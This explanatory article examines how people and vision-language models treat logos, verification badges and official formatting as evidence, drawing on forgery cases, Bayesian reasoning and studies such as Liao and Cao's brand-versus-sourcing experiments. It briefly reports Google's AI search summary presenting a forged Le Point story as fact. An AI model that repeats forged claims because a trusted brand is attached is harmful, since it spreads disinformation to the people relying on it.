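# Visual authority cues: how vision-language models weigh logos, badges and official formatting as evidence

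## What is a visual authority cue, and when is it good evidence?

A visual authority cue is a visible mark in an image that suggests a trusted source or an endorsement, such as a newspaper's logo, a verification badge or a government seal. People use these marks to decide what to believe, so forgers copy them. The marks also matter for vision-language models, which take images and text together as input and answer in text or choose actions. Users now ask these models whether screenshots of news stories, posts and documents are real.

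One such screenshot appeared on X on September 24, 2026. It looked like a New York Post story about a Jewish student driven off campus by an antisemitic attack on her dorm door, and it included separate pictures of a vandalized door and a woman. The account that posted it claimed that the student had staged the attack, and it asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a yes or no answer.

The screenshot raises three separate questions, so a yes or no answer isn't enough. The first is whether the New York Post published the story. This is a question of authenticity, meaning whether an item really comes from the source it appears to come from. Lead Stories searched the newspaper's website for the headline and found nothing (*New York Post Did NOT Publish Article About Jewish Student's Dorm Door*, 2026). The second is whether the New York Post is reliable. This bears on credibility, which is how believable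 people or models judge a source or message to be, and a search for one headline cannot settle it. The third is whether the attack happened. Lead Stories traced the photograph of the door to a 2021 report of vandalism at a synagogue in Tucson, Arizona. Grok brought up a real but unrelated incident, then correctly called the screenshot a fabrication.

Whether an article is authentic and whether its claims are true are separate questions. In March 2026 a fake Euronews article quoted the Hungarian opposition leader Péter Magyar as calling Donald Trump a "senile grandpa". *Impersonating Euronews* (Paternoster and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reported that the article used a real byline and sat on a website with no connection to the broadcaster. This showed that the article was fake but didn't show that the quote was false, since a forger can put a true story under a stolen logo. To check the quote,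 Malashenko (2026), in *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*, relied on the full recording of the rally, in which Magyar did not say it. A single image can also be only partly authentic. Lead Stories' *FAKE Screenshot Swaps Photo Of Real CNN Article* (2026) concerns a genuine CNN headline from 2018 above a photograph that CNN had not used with it.

### The kinds of cue

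Most visual authority cues fall into one of these groups:

- Outlet names and logos. A publication's masthead is its name or logo as shown at the top of its page. The name and the logo are separable cues. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, a study of how models judge news screenshots, rendered the same articles with the outlet's name as text, with its logo alone, with an invented masthead and with none. They also treated the web domain and the named author as cues in their own right.
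- Chyrons, the caption bars across the lower part of a television news picture. Together with a channel's logo and typeface, a chyron makes a clip look like a broadcast. In September 2026 Euronews (2026) exposed a fabricated video report that used its visual likeness to claim that a Ukrainian soldier had killed three NATO servicemen during an exercise in Latvia.
- Verification and endorsement badges, such as the check mark beside an account name or an emblem reading "fact-checked".
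- Official headings and seals: letterheads, crests, stamps, the caption at the top of a court filing.
- Page layout, meaning the columns, colors and typefaces by which a regular reader recognizes a site at a glance. Forgers copy whole pages. USCYBERCOM's *Russian Disinformation Campaign “DoppelGänger” Unmasked* (2024), a notice from the US military's cyber command, describes an operation that had run cloned websites since at least May 2022, on domain names close to those of real media.
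- Watermarks, in the sense of a visible name or logo laid over a picture, as photo agencies do. (Invisible watermarks, which only software can detect, are a technical means of proving origin.)

A visual authority cue is good evidence only to the extent that someone controls who can display it. On a social network, the platform draws the check mark, and ordinary account holders cannot add one beside their own names. But anyone can add one to a screenshot, so a check mark there is not reliable evidence that the platform put it there. Similarly, a browser controls its own address bar, but anyone can change the address shown in a screenshot.

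Many people read too much into even a genuine badge. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019) explain in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* that, under the rules of the time, a site verified an account by confirming who owned it, without assessing whether the owner was trustworthy. They add that most sites did not require verified owners to post only facts. Twitter conceded that users took its badge for an endorsement or a sign of importance. Vaidya and colleagues call it a logical fallacy to equate authenticity with credibility, since any account can post true or false claims, whether or not it is verified.

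### How a vision-language model reads an image

Whether a model can tell a real masthead from a copy depends partly on what information reaches it. Companies publish little about their leading models, but a common design passes an image encoder's output through a projector to a language model.

The image encoder turns pixels into features, lists of numbers that represent what is in the picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential encoder called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. CLIP was trained to match each image with its text, using 32,768 pairs in each training step. One network converted each image into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and another did the same for each text. Training adjusted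 both networks so that the vectors of a true pair pointed in similar directions, while those of the more than one billion wrong pairings in each step pointed in different directions.

An encoder learns a good deal about brands from matching images with captions. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pairs with 500,000 search queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles. The queries very likely included the names of famous newspapers and broadcasters. CLIP also learned to recognize writing in images without separate training. But the matching task doesn't teach it to distinguish real documents from forgeries. If a forged front page and a real one both have the caption "New York Times front page", both are correct matches, and training pushes CLIP to give them similar features.

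The projector connects the encoder to the language model. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. The projector, often a small network, converts the image features into vectors of the same size, so the language model can process them like text tokens. One version of CLIP cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and a simple projector produces one image token for each square.

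The language model then receives the image tokens and the user's question in one sequence and generates an answer token by token. Each layer combines information from different positions, so the tokens that cover a logo can affect how the model processes the headline underneath or the question.

A model gets only pixels from an image, so an exact copy of a Reuters page gives it the same input as the original. To tell them apart, the model would need something beyond the image, such as a web search, a known fact that contradicts the story, or a technical record of provenance (where an item came from and how it was changed). Many forgeries are imperfect, and a model may notice a wrong typeface or an odd date, but such errors become rarer as forgeries improve.

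### Logits and log-odds

For every token that could come next, a language model computes a score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often use logits to measure a model's judgement before it outputs an answer. Liao and Cao showed models a news page, asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and required a one-word answer. They then subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes".

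The logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means even odds, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If "Yes" has a logit of 4 and "No" a logit of 2, the log-odds are 2 and the odds are about 7.4 to 1. If those are the only two answers, the probability of "Yes" is 88%. The scale is useful because it shows changes that are hard to see in probabilities. One extra unit moves a model from 50% to 73%, but moves a model at 95% only to 98%, although the odds grow by the same factor in both cases.

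The wording of the question matters as much as the arithmetic. If a model is shown a forged New York Times page and answers "Yes" to the question above, it is correct if "this" means the newspaper but wrong if "this" means the page. A high score measures how credible the model considers the newspaper, and does not by itself show that the model believes the page is authentic.

### What a logo is worth as evidence

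How far a logo should move anyone, person or model, follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In its odds form the rule is:

P(genuine | logo) / P(fake | logo) = (P(genuine) / P(fake)) × (P(logo | genuine) / P(logo | fake))

The left side is the odds that an item is genuine after someone sees the logo. The right side contains the prior odds, which are the odds before anyone sees the logo, and the likelihood ratio, which compares how often genuine items carry the logo with how often fakes do.

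Suppose an item attributed to a newspaper is as likely to be genuine as fake, and that 95% of genuine items carry the paper's logo but only 5% of fakes do. The likelihood ratio is 95/5, or 19, so seeing the logo raises the probability that the item is genuine from 50% to 95%. Now suppose forgers start putting the logo on 90% of their fakes. The ratio falls to 95/90, about 1.06, and the logo raises the probability only to about 51%. The logo has lost nearly all its value as evidence because more fakes carry it, even though it looks the same and appears on genuine items as often as before.

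Bayes' rule is additive in log-odds, so the logo should add 2.94 units when few fakes carry it and 0.05 when most do. A model that adds three units in both settings is right in the first but gives the logo far too much weight in the second.

Once forgers have adapted, a missing logo still justifies some suspicion, but the logo's presence justifies hardly any extra trust. Now 5% of genuine items and 10% of fakes lack the logo, so its absence halves the odds that an item is genuine and lowers the probability to 33%.

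Forgers do behave this way. *Russische Medienfälschungen* (Wannenmacher, 2026) summarizes the counts in *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, a report by NewsGuard, a US organization that rates news sites for reliability. NewsGuard found 906 fake reports and videos under the names of 163 real outlets since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and attributed them to three Russian influence operations. It counted 44 in the first half of 2025 and 421 in the first half of 2026. One of the operations, Matryoshka, puts out about a dozen fake videos a day.

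These figures cover only detected fakes, and they do not give a likelihood ratio, which requires both the share of fakes that carry a logo and the share of genuine items that do. They also do not give the prior odds that an item is genuine, which depend heavily on where it appears. A story on the BBC's own website is almost certainly the BBC's, but the same story in a screenshot from an anonymous account is much less likely to be. If only one item in ten is genuine, a logo with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability to only 68%.

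When a page has the right logo, the right layout and a real journalist's byline, the second and third cues add little to the first, because a forger who copies a page copies all of them at once. The fake Magyar article, for example, had both Euronews' look and a real byline. Treating three such cues as independent, with a ratio of 19 each, would multiply the odds by nearly 7,000 and greatly overstate the evidence.

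### From logo to source, and from source to claim

To believe a claim because of a logo is to make two inferences. One runs from the logo to the source: this page has the Reuters logo, so Reuters published it. The other runs from the source to the claim: Reuters published it, so it is probably true. If the logo bears on the claim only through the source, the two combine like this:

P(true | logo) = P(genuine | logo) × P(true | genuine) + P(fake | logo) × P(true | fake)

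Suppose 98% of what the outlet publishes is true, and 10% of what forgers publish under its name happens to be true. When few fakes carry the logo, an item with the logo has a 95% chance of being genuine, and its claim has a 94% chance of being true. When most fakes carry it, the claim's chance of being true drops to 55%, even though the outlet is as reliable as before. Someone who still gives the claim 98% is right about the outlet but hasn't considered whether it published the item.

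Deference to a good source is therefore often sound. Few readers can check a casualty figure or a clinical result for themselves, and an outlet's record is evidence about the accuracy of its next report. Liao and Cao found that outlet names and logos strongly affect models' judgements, but they regard most of the models' trust in reputable outlets as warranted and do not propose to remove it. Deference goes wrong when nothing ensures that content bearing a source's logo came from that source. It can also go wrong when the source itself is unreliable. If a reader confirms beyond doubt that a tabloid published a story, but only half of that tabloid's stories are true, the story still has only a 50% chance of being true.

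A forged logo can also mislead a model indirectly, through text that cites the supposed source. In April 2026, a fake article with the logo and layout of the French magazine Le Point circulated on Telegram channels close to the Kremlin. It claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after medical treatment in France. Wannenmacher, citing NewsGuard, reports that three days later Google's AI-written search summary presented the invented story as fact, based on a report that cited Le Point. Google says that the result cannot be reproduced. If NewsGuard's account is right, the summary did not need the forged logo, because the report had already attributed the story to Le Point.

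## How far do people rely on logos, badges and professional design?

Studies differ on how much people rely on logos, badges and professional design, and the results depend heavily on how researchers measure reliance. Appearance seems to matter a great deal when researchers ask people what they look at or show them whole fake websites. Researchers who add or remove a single badge or logo mostly find a small effect or none.

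### Website design and phishing

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002), 2,684 people each judged the credibility of two live websites on a similar topic, such as health or news. The researchers counted which features people mentioned in their 2,440 comments. "Design look", which covers layout, typography, font size and color, came up in 46.1% of the comments, more than any other feature. The accuracy of the information came up in 14.3%, the site's name or reputation in 14.1%, and the identity of whoever ran it in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, although people in a poll released that April had called such policies vital.

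People commented on design more often for finance sites (54.6%) than for news sites (39.6%). In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts judging sites in their own fields cared far less about looks than about the breadth, depth and quality of the information. Perhaps people fall back on appearance when they can't assess the content. But Fogg and colleagues counted what people noticed. They did not test whether changing a site's design changed its ratings, or whether people could recognize a forgery.

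*Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) tested how well people can tell real websites from phishing sites, which are fakes built to steal passwords or other information. The researchers showed 22 university students and staff 20 working websites and asked whether each was legitimate, how confident they were and why. They scored the answers for 19 sites, 7 real and 12 fake, and used the last to test how people respond to a security warning. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, yet good phishing sites fooled 90% of them. The average score was 11.6 out of 19, slightly below the 12 they would have got by calling every site fake.

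Most of the useful evidence was outside the page, in the browser's address bar and security signs, but 23% of the participants never looked there. A forger can even paste a picture of the padlock that browsers use to mark a secure connection into the page itself. When the browser warned about a suspect security certificate, 15 of the 22 participants carried on without hesitation. Age, education and computer experience did not significantly predict who would be fooled, though a study of 22 people could have detected only a strong relationship.

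These fakes copied whole pages, so the experiment can't show how much the logos contributed. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger phishing study, comes closer to isolating the effect of graphics. It found that those showing a third party's endorsement made pages seem more authentic when the web address was also deceptive. An odd-looking address such as www-wellsfargo.com, which matched the page's content, could still earn high ratings. But pages that overemphasized security seemed less authentic.

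### Verification badges

A badge is easier to isolate than a design, because researchers can show the same post with and without it. Vaidya and colleagues did this in two online experiments, with 748 participants in 2017 and 2,041 in 2018. The larger one used seven tweets:

- a good and a bad review of the same restaurant;
- a warning about bacteria in soda fountains;
- a warning about coffee and heart disease, from an account with or without "MD" in its name;
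- a forecast of higher grocery bills, from a trade association or from a couple.

Each tweet came in three versions: with Twitter's check mark, with the words "Verified account", or with neither. This made 21 conditions, and each participant saw only one. The researchers invented all the accounts, so no participant could already know them.

Vaidya and colleagues first asked whether the tweet made people more or less likely to act, for instance by eating at the restaurant, because asking whether they believed it might have hinted at the study's purpose. With the check mark, 53.1% would act on the tweet, compared with 53.8% with the words and 51.2% with neither. In the statistical model, the check mark multiplied the odds of a more favorable answer by 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.31). That is an effect of 0.07 in log-odds, and an effect much above 0.27 is unlikely given the data.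 The "MD" made no significant difference either. When participants explained their answers, 70.7% cited the content of the tweet and only 1.4% mentioned the badge or its absence. Many had not noticed it, and only 57% could later say, with at least some confidence, whether they had seen one.

Verification badges also did little to raise people's confidence in posts by real experts. For *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*, Neely and Witkowski (2024) showed 534 social media users in Florida two posts about vaccines by doctors on X (formerly Twitter), with the blue check mark edited out of half the copies. For a post about COVID-19 vaccines, 58.3% of those who saw the badge were confident that the information was accurate, against 55.2% of those who didn't. For a post about measles vaccines, the figures were 59.9% and 54.7%. Neither difference was statistically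 significant. Political affiliation and trust in public health officials mattered much more. Edgerly and Vraga (2019) had also found no significant effect for a tweet about news.

These null results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Neely and Witkowski had about 267 people in each group, so a difference had to reach roughly eight percentage points to be statistically significant. Both of the differences they found favored the badge, and their study could easily have missed a real effect of three to five points.

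By contrast, Morris and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who answered a questionnaire considered the verification badge an important sign of a tweet's credibility. As Vaidya and colleagues explain, the questionnaire asked people directly which features they take into account, without reference to any particular tweet. Morris and colleagues also ran an experiment, but they did not vary the badge in it. Their finding about the badge therefore reflects what people believe about their own judgement, which can differ from how they judge. Asking about a badge can also make it seem important. After Vaidya and colleagues drew attention to the badge, the share of participants who mentioned it rose from 1.4% to 45.4%. Some of them may have been trying to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

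### Professional credentials and the "virtual lab coat"

Readers can learn little about a stranger's expertise from proof that the stranger is using their real name. Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual lab coats*, therefore tested a badge that confirmed where a tweet's author works. In their first experiment, 525 people in the UK each saw one tweet about either coffee and heart disease or cattle disease and grocery bills, adapted from the tweets used by Vaidya and colleagues. The tweet's author had no badge, an ordinary identity badge, or a badge confirming employment at University College Hospital.

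The hospital badge raised the credibility of the claim about coffee by 1.00 on a standardized scale, where the researchers treated anything within 0.1 of zero as no effect. It also raised the credibility of the claim about grocery bills by 0.68, although working at a hospital doesn't qualify someone to forecast food prices. Geels and colleagues call this the virtual lab coat effect, in which a verified credential makes claims outside the person's field more credible.

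The identity badge also had an effect, raising the credibility of the coffee claim by 0.73, but its effect on the grocery claim was inconclusive. The coffee result conflicts with the null result of Vaidya and colleagues, possibly because the studies asked different questions. Geels and colleagues asked how credible the message was, and someone who rarely drinks coffee can believe a warning about it without changing any habit. But the difference in questions can't fully explain the conflict, because the effect did not recur in a second experiment that also asked about credibility directly.

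That experiment, in December 2022, used posts from a generic social network and replaced the grocery topic with cybersecurity. The analysis covered 491 people. When people first saw the posts, a medical credential badge made a medical post's author seem more credible, but its effect on the credibility of the message was inconclusive for both topics. The virtual lab coat effect appeared only after the researchers explained what the badges meant and showed people the same post again. The medical badge then raised the credibility of the medical claim by 2.01 and the cybersecurity claim by 1.62. Even the identity badge raised message credibility at this second viewing, by 1.17 on average.

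The explanation was meant to help people judge better, but it seems to have made them rely on the badge more. Part of the increase may come from the procedure, since people who have just read about badges can guess what the second round of questions is for. Geels and colleagues also note that the gap often came from lower ratings for posts without a badge. Once people know that a badge exists, they may judge authors who lack it more harshly.

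### When Twitter sold the check mark

In the experiments described so far, the researchers defined what the badge meant, but on Twitter its meaning changed while its look stayed the same. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trace this history in *Account Verification on Social Media*. Twitter introduced verification in 2009 to deal with impostors, and other large platforms later copied the idea and the icon. To be verified, an account had to be active, notable and authentic, and its owner had to prove their identity, for example with a photo of a driver's license.

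Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, US users could get a blue check mark for $8 a month. The new rules banned impersonation and required a confirmed phone number and an account more than 90 days old, but they no longer required proof of identity. An impostor used a paid check mark to pose as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then Eli Lilly had lost billions of dollars in market value, although Xiao and colleagues caution that it is hard to say how much of the fall the tweet caused.

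In January 2023 they surveyed 299 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender and race. Asked what a "verified" badge means in general, 61% wrote that the account holder is who they claim to be, and only 7% mentioned credibility or factual reliability. Vaidya and colleagues had found much the same in 2018, when 74% of their participants could define verification correctly. Most people, then, knew what a badge was supposed to mean. Many did not know what Twitter still checked:

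| Question about Twitter's check marks | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Believed that a blue check required confirmed identity (it no longer did) | 52% |
| Knew that a blue check required payment | 57% |
| Did not know what a gold check meant (a business or other organization) | 80% |
| Did not know what a gray check meant (a government body or official) | 87% |

At least 25 of the 299 respondents must have believed that Twitter required both payment and proof of identity, since the first two groups add up to more than the whole sample. The confusion is understandable because accounts verified under the old rules still had their blue checks, so the same icon could mean that Twitter had confirmed the user's identity or that the user had paid $8.

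The survey revealed a risk that the badge experiments could not, which is that someone who knows authentic accounts sometimes post falsehoods could still accept an impostor as authentic because they misunderstand the platform's new rules. Xiao and colleagues also compared the status of 2.85 million accounts before and after the rules changed, and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a blue check. They think this suggests that some buyers were exploiting the misunderstanding.

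In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros for breaking the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its grounds was that X's check mark deceived users, because anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account.

### Publishers' logos on news

The badge experiments used invented accounts with no reputation, but a video can borrow a famous news organization's reputation by copying its logo. In 2018 a video with the BBC's logo and graphics, reporting a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, spread so fast on WhatsApp that the BBC had to issue a clarification. A company had made the video to test its clients' reactions to a disaster and had posted it on YouTube as fiction, but the copies on WhatsApp circulated without that explanation.

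Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, recount this case and test how well the tactic works. They showed 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK a realistic message about climate change or voter identification laws. The news in it was either true or false, and it either came with an image of the BBC News logo, the BBC's web address and a link, or named no source. Participants then rated its accuracy from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), where 2 meant "not sure". These were the average ratings:

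| | No source | BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| True news | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False news | 1.65 | 1.89 |

Attributing a message to the BBC raised its average rating by about 0.20, slightly more than the 0.16 advantage of true messages over false ones. A false message with the BBC's name was rated about as highly as a true one without it. Both effects were small, though. The BBC's name explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and the average stayed close to "not sure" even when the name was present. The experiment also can't separate the logo's effect from those of the address and the link.

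In a study by Vaccari and colleagues, the BBC's name made people believe both true and false messages a little more, and didn't help them tell one from the other. The gap between true and false messages was 0.19 without a source and 0.13 with the BBC, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). That is too weak to support the researchers' claim that the credible source disrupted people's ability to tell true from false. The BBC's name also made people less likely to ask the sender for more information, which matters on WhatsApp because encryption prevents the platform from checking messages and other users are the main safeguard.

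In 2020 Dias and colleagues ran experiments that varied how visible the publisher was in mock Facebook posts, using real headlines from the outlets. According to Vaccari and colleagues, this had no overall effect on how plausible people found the headlines. People already found headlines from trusted outlets more plausible, so they learned little from the name. The experiments suggest that the name matters only when an outlet's reputation conflicts with the headline's plausibility, as when a reputable outlet has published something misleading. A forger creates the same conflict by putting a trusted logo on an implausible story.

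Local outlets can have an effect too. Vaccari and colleagues describe a study in Colombia and Mexico by Munger and colleagues (2024), in which people found false WhatsApp stories more credible and were more willing to share them when the message linked to the outlet that had published them. In Hong Kong, Tsang (2021) found that naming a source for a story about the police had no effect across the whole sample. It changed the judgement only of people who supported the then-disputed extradition bill and saw the story attributed to an outlet close to the opposition. The effect of a logo therefore depends on what the reader thinks of the outlet.

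### People and models with the same labels

Few experiments give people and language models the same test. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma or a slippery slope. Each participant saw all the comments with the same label ("written by human", "written by AI" or one of two labels describing a mixture of both) or with no label. People had in fact written every comment with help from AI. Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated the same comments with the same labels and instructions.

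The human label made people much more lenient toward fallacious comments. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating for these comments was 3.35 when the label named a human author and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance, compared with 2.40 without a label and 2.53 with the AI label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label. A statistical test detected some overall effect, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed more from one another, with average ratings for fallacious comments between 2.19 and 2.68.

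On this task, the labels swayed people far more than they swayed the models. This doesn't show that models rely less on authority in general, because the labels were words, with no image, logo or outlet, and "human" is a much vaguer source than the BBC. Nahar and colleagues limit their conclusion to fallacies in short comments, and they cite earlier work in which authority cues influenced both human and model judges.

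The task also gave the models little reason to use the label. Finding a fallacy requires only the argument, because who wrote it doesn't affect whether the conclusion follows. For news, an outlet's record is real evidence, and Liao and Cao found that names and logos do sway models there.

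## Does a news outlet's name or logo outweigh what the article says?

Liao and Cao asked seven vision-language models whether a page was "a credible, trustworthy news source", and in five of them the outlet's name affected the answer more than the quality of the article's sourcing did. But that question is about the source, so an answer that depends mainly on the outlet may be correct. Other researchers have asked models about the claims themselves, using text without images, and found that the source still affected the answers, though often only slightly.

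### The same articles under eight names

Liao and Cao used screenshots of six neutral news articles on subjects such as a reservoir, a telescope and vaccine storage. Each screenshot showed a real outlet's name, its logo, an invented masthead or none of these. The invented masthead is a control that shows whether a masthead raises the score even when the outlet isn't real.

The researchers chose four outlets with a reputation for accuracy and four tabloids. They did most of their tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each outlet's score is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", averaged over the six articles. The last column gives ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets for accuracy and political bias:

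| Outlet | Score with name | Score with logo | Media Bias/Fact Check rating (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 | 0.0 |
| The New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 | 1.4 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 | 2.1 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 | 6.0 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

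The same articles scored +6.32 under the name The New York Times and −4.59 under the name National Enquirer. This difference of 10.91 means the odds of a "Yes" were about 55,000 times higher for the Times.

The model's ranking of the outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The task was also fairly easy, because the outlets fall into two obvious groups, four reputable outlets and four tabloids. A model that could tell the groups apart but ordered the outlets within each at random would average 0.76.

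The model ranked the British tabloids in the reverse of their order on Media Bias/Fact Check, which puts The Sun ahead of the Daily Mirror and the Mirror ahead of the Daily Mail. Its largest error was the Daily Mail, which it scored as mildly credible although Media Bias/Fact Check gives the paper a low rating. Liao and Cao also count its ranking of the BBC below The Guardian as an error, but the ratings they use put the two in the same order.

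Logos alone gave a similar ranking over a smaller range, 7.08. The BBC scored two units higher with its logo than with its name, while the National Enquirer's logo hurt its score far less than its name did. Liao and Cao conclude that the model recognizes an outlet's visual identity as well as its written name. The two are hard to separate completely because many logos contain writing. The BBC's logo consists of its three initials, which a model may read as text.

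The reputable outlets' pages all had a broadsheet layout and the tabloids' pages a tabloid one, which could explain some of the gap between the groups' scores, but probably not much. With a generic masthead, the broadsheet page scored 0.76 and the tabloid page 0.00, a much smaller difference than the average gap of 5.79 between the two groups. The Daily Mail and the National Enquirer had the same layout, yet their scores differed by 6.07.

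The ranking barely changed when the researchers translated the articles and the question into Chinese and Spanish. It was also similar for screenshots of live websites from seven of the outlets, although those sites differ in content and design as well as in name.

### A trusted name above weak sourcing

The neutral articles gave the model little reason to doubt them. For a harder test, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article, with the same facts and nearly the same length. One version cited named people and public records in measured language. The other had anonymous "sources say" attributions, no records and sensational framing. Putting both versions of all six articles under all eight names made 96 pages. These were the average scores, with the probability of "Yes" if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers:

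| | Well sourced | Poorly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlets | +4.87 (99%) | +1.58 (83%) |
| Tabloids | −1.00 (27%) | −4.21 (1%) |

When the outlet and the sourcing conflicted, the average answer matched the outlet's reputation. Poorly sourced articles under a reputable name still got a "Yes", and well-sourced articles under a tabloid's name got a "No". The tabloids' average of −1.00 is largely due to the National Enquirer, which Liao and Cao single out as the exception that stayed negative even with good sourcing.

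Good sourcing raised the model's scores by 3.29 for the reputable outlets and 3.21 for the tabloids. But the tabloids started almost six units lower, so even with good sourcing they scored below the reputable outlets without it.

### The Source-Override Index

Liao and Cao express this comparison as a single number, the Source-Override Index. It is the size of a source cue's effect on the credibility score divided by the size of the effect of the article's evidence:

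Source-Override Index = |effect of the cue| / |effect of the evidence|

An index above 1 means that the cue counts for more than the evidence. Both effects come from a linear regression, which fits the scores with this equation:

score = β₀ + β(brand) × brand + β(evidence) × evidence

Here "brand" is +1 for a reputable outlet and −1 for a tabloid, and "evidence" is +1 for good sourcing and −1 for poor sourcing. Because −1 and +1 are two apart, each coefficient is half the difference between the average scores. Reputable outlets scored 5.87 higher than tabloids when the sourcing was good and 5.79 higher when it was poor. The average difference is 5.83, so the brand coefficient is 2.92. Well-sourced articles scored 3.25 higher on average than poorly sourced ones, so the evidence coefficient is 1.62. Dividing the brand coefficient by the evidence coefficient gives an index of about 1.8 (1.79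 from the unrounded coefficients, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.41 to 2.36).

The researchers then calculated the index for seven models. They also tested the web domain as a cue by showing either nytimes.com or infowars.com (a US site known for conspiracy theories) in the address bar of otherwise identical pages with a generic masthead.

| Model | Index for outlet's name | Index for web domain |
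|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five models, and the domain did so in four. Other cues, such as a famous journalist's byline, nearly always counted for less than the evidence.

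Liao and Cao conclude that the effect of the brand grows with model size, but the index shows no clear growth for the outlet's name. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outlet was 0.77 in SmolVLM-2B and 12.89 in InternVL3-14B, and larger models also tended to rank the outlets better. However, some models produce larger logits than others whatever the question, and Liao and Cao warn against comparing raw scores between models. The index avoids this problem because the scale cancels out. For the outlet's name, it is lower in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one, and highest in the mid-sized InternVL3 model. Only the index for the domain rises steadily with size, and only the InternVL3 family has enough models to show this.

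The index also depends on which outlets and articles the researchers compare. The New York Times and InfoWars are an extreme contrast, and a milder one would give a lower index. The Guardian and the Daily Mirror differed by 3.36 in the first experiment, about the same as the effect of good sourcing in the second, so an index for that pair would be close to 1. An article with an absurd claim or impossible figures might also lower a model's score far more than one that cites anonymous sources.

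### Was the model answering a question about the outlet?

An index above 1 may not be a fault for the question that Liao and Cao asked. An outlet's record over many years is better evidence of whether it is "a credible, trustworthy news source" than the sourcing of one article, and a well-informed person might also answer mainly from the name. Liao and Cao consider most of this trust warranted, but they did not give people the same pages, so there is no human score for comparison.

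Liao and Cao base their case for calling the result a failure on a second question, "Does this article cite specific named sources, records, or figures?" The answers depended heavily on the sourcing (a coefficient of 4.71) and hardly at all on the outlet (−0.13). They infer that the model can detect good evidence but relies on the outlet when it judges credibility. The result is equally consistent with the model answering each question as worded, using the outlet when asked about the source and the text when asked about the article. An instruction to weigh only the evidence almost eliminated the outlet's effect, which is also compatible with both explanations.

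Asking whether the article's claims are true would help to decide between these possibilities. Liao and Cao tried four other wordings, but their appendix gives only short labels for them, such as "reliable", "trust" and "factual", so it's unclear whether any of them asked about the claims. The wording clearly mattered, since the range between outlets fell from 10.92 to between 3.30 and 4.58, and for two of the wordings the agreement with the original ranking dropped to about 0.5. Liao and Cao calculated the index only for the original question.

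If the scores did measure belief in the articles' claims, the outlet's effect would be hard to justify, because a gap of 5.83 multiplies the odds by about 340. Suppose 98% of a reputable outlet's stories are true and 70% of a tabloid's are. Knowing for certain which of them published a story should then change the odds that it is true by a factor of only 21, and a screenshot doesn't establish the publisher for certain.

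The experiment also doesn't include the question of whether the outlet published the page at all, which matters most for forgeries. The right answer would have been no for every page in the main experiments, because the researchers made them all themselves. Finally, all seven models are small and open, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the results may not carry over to leading commercial models.

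### When the question is about the claim

Experiments with text come closer to showing whether a source changes what a model accepts as fact. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open language models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing, such as the nationality of a woman called Sarah Kim, and had them choose between the two answers. The researchers first measured the probability of each answer with no source given, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probabilities changed. Because the facts and sources were invented, the models could not rely on what they had learned about either in training.

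Overall, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 tended to accept the version from the newspaper with the larger circulation or the social media user with more followers.

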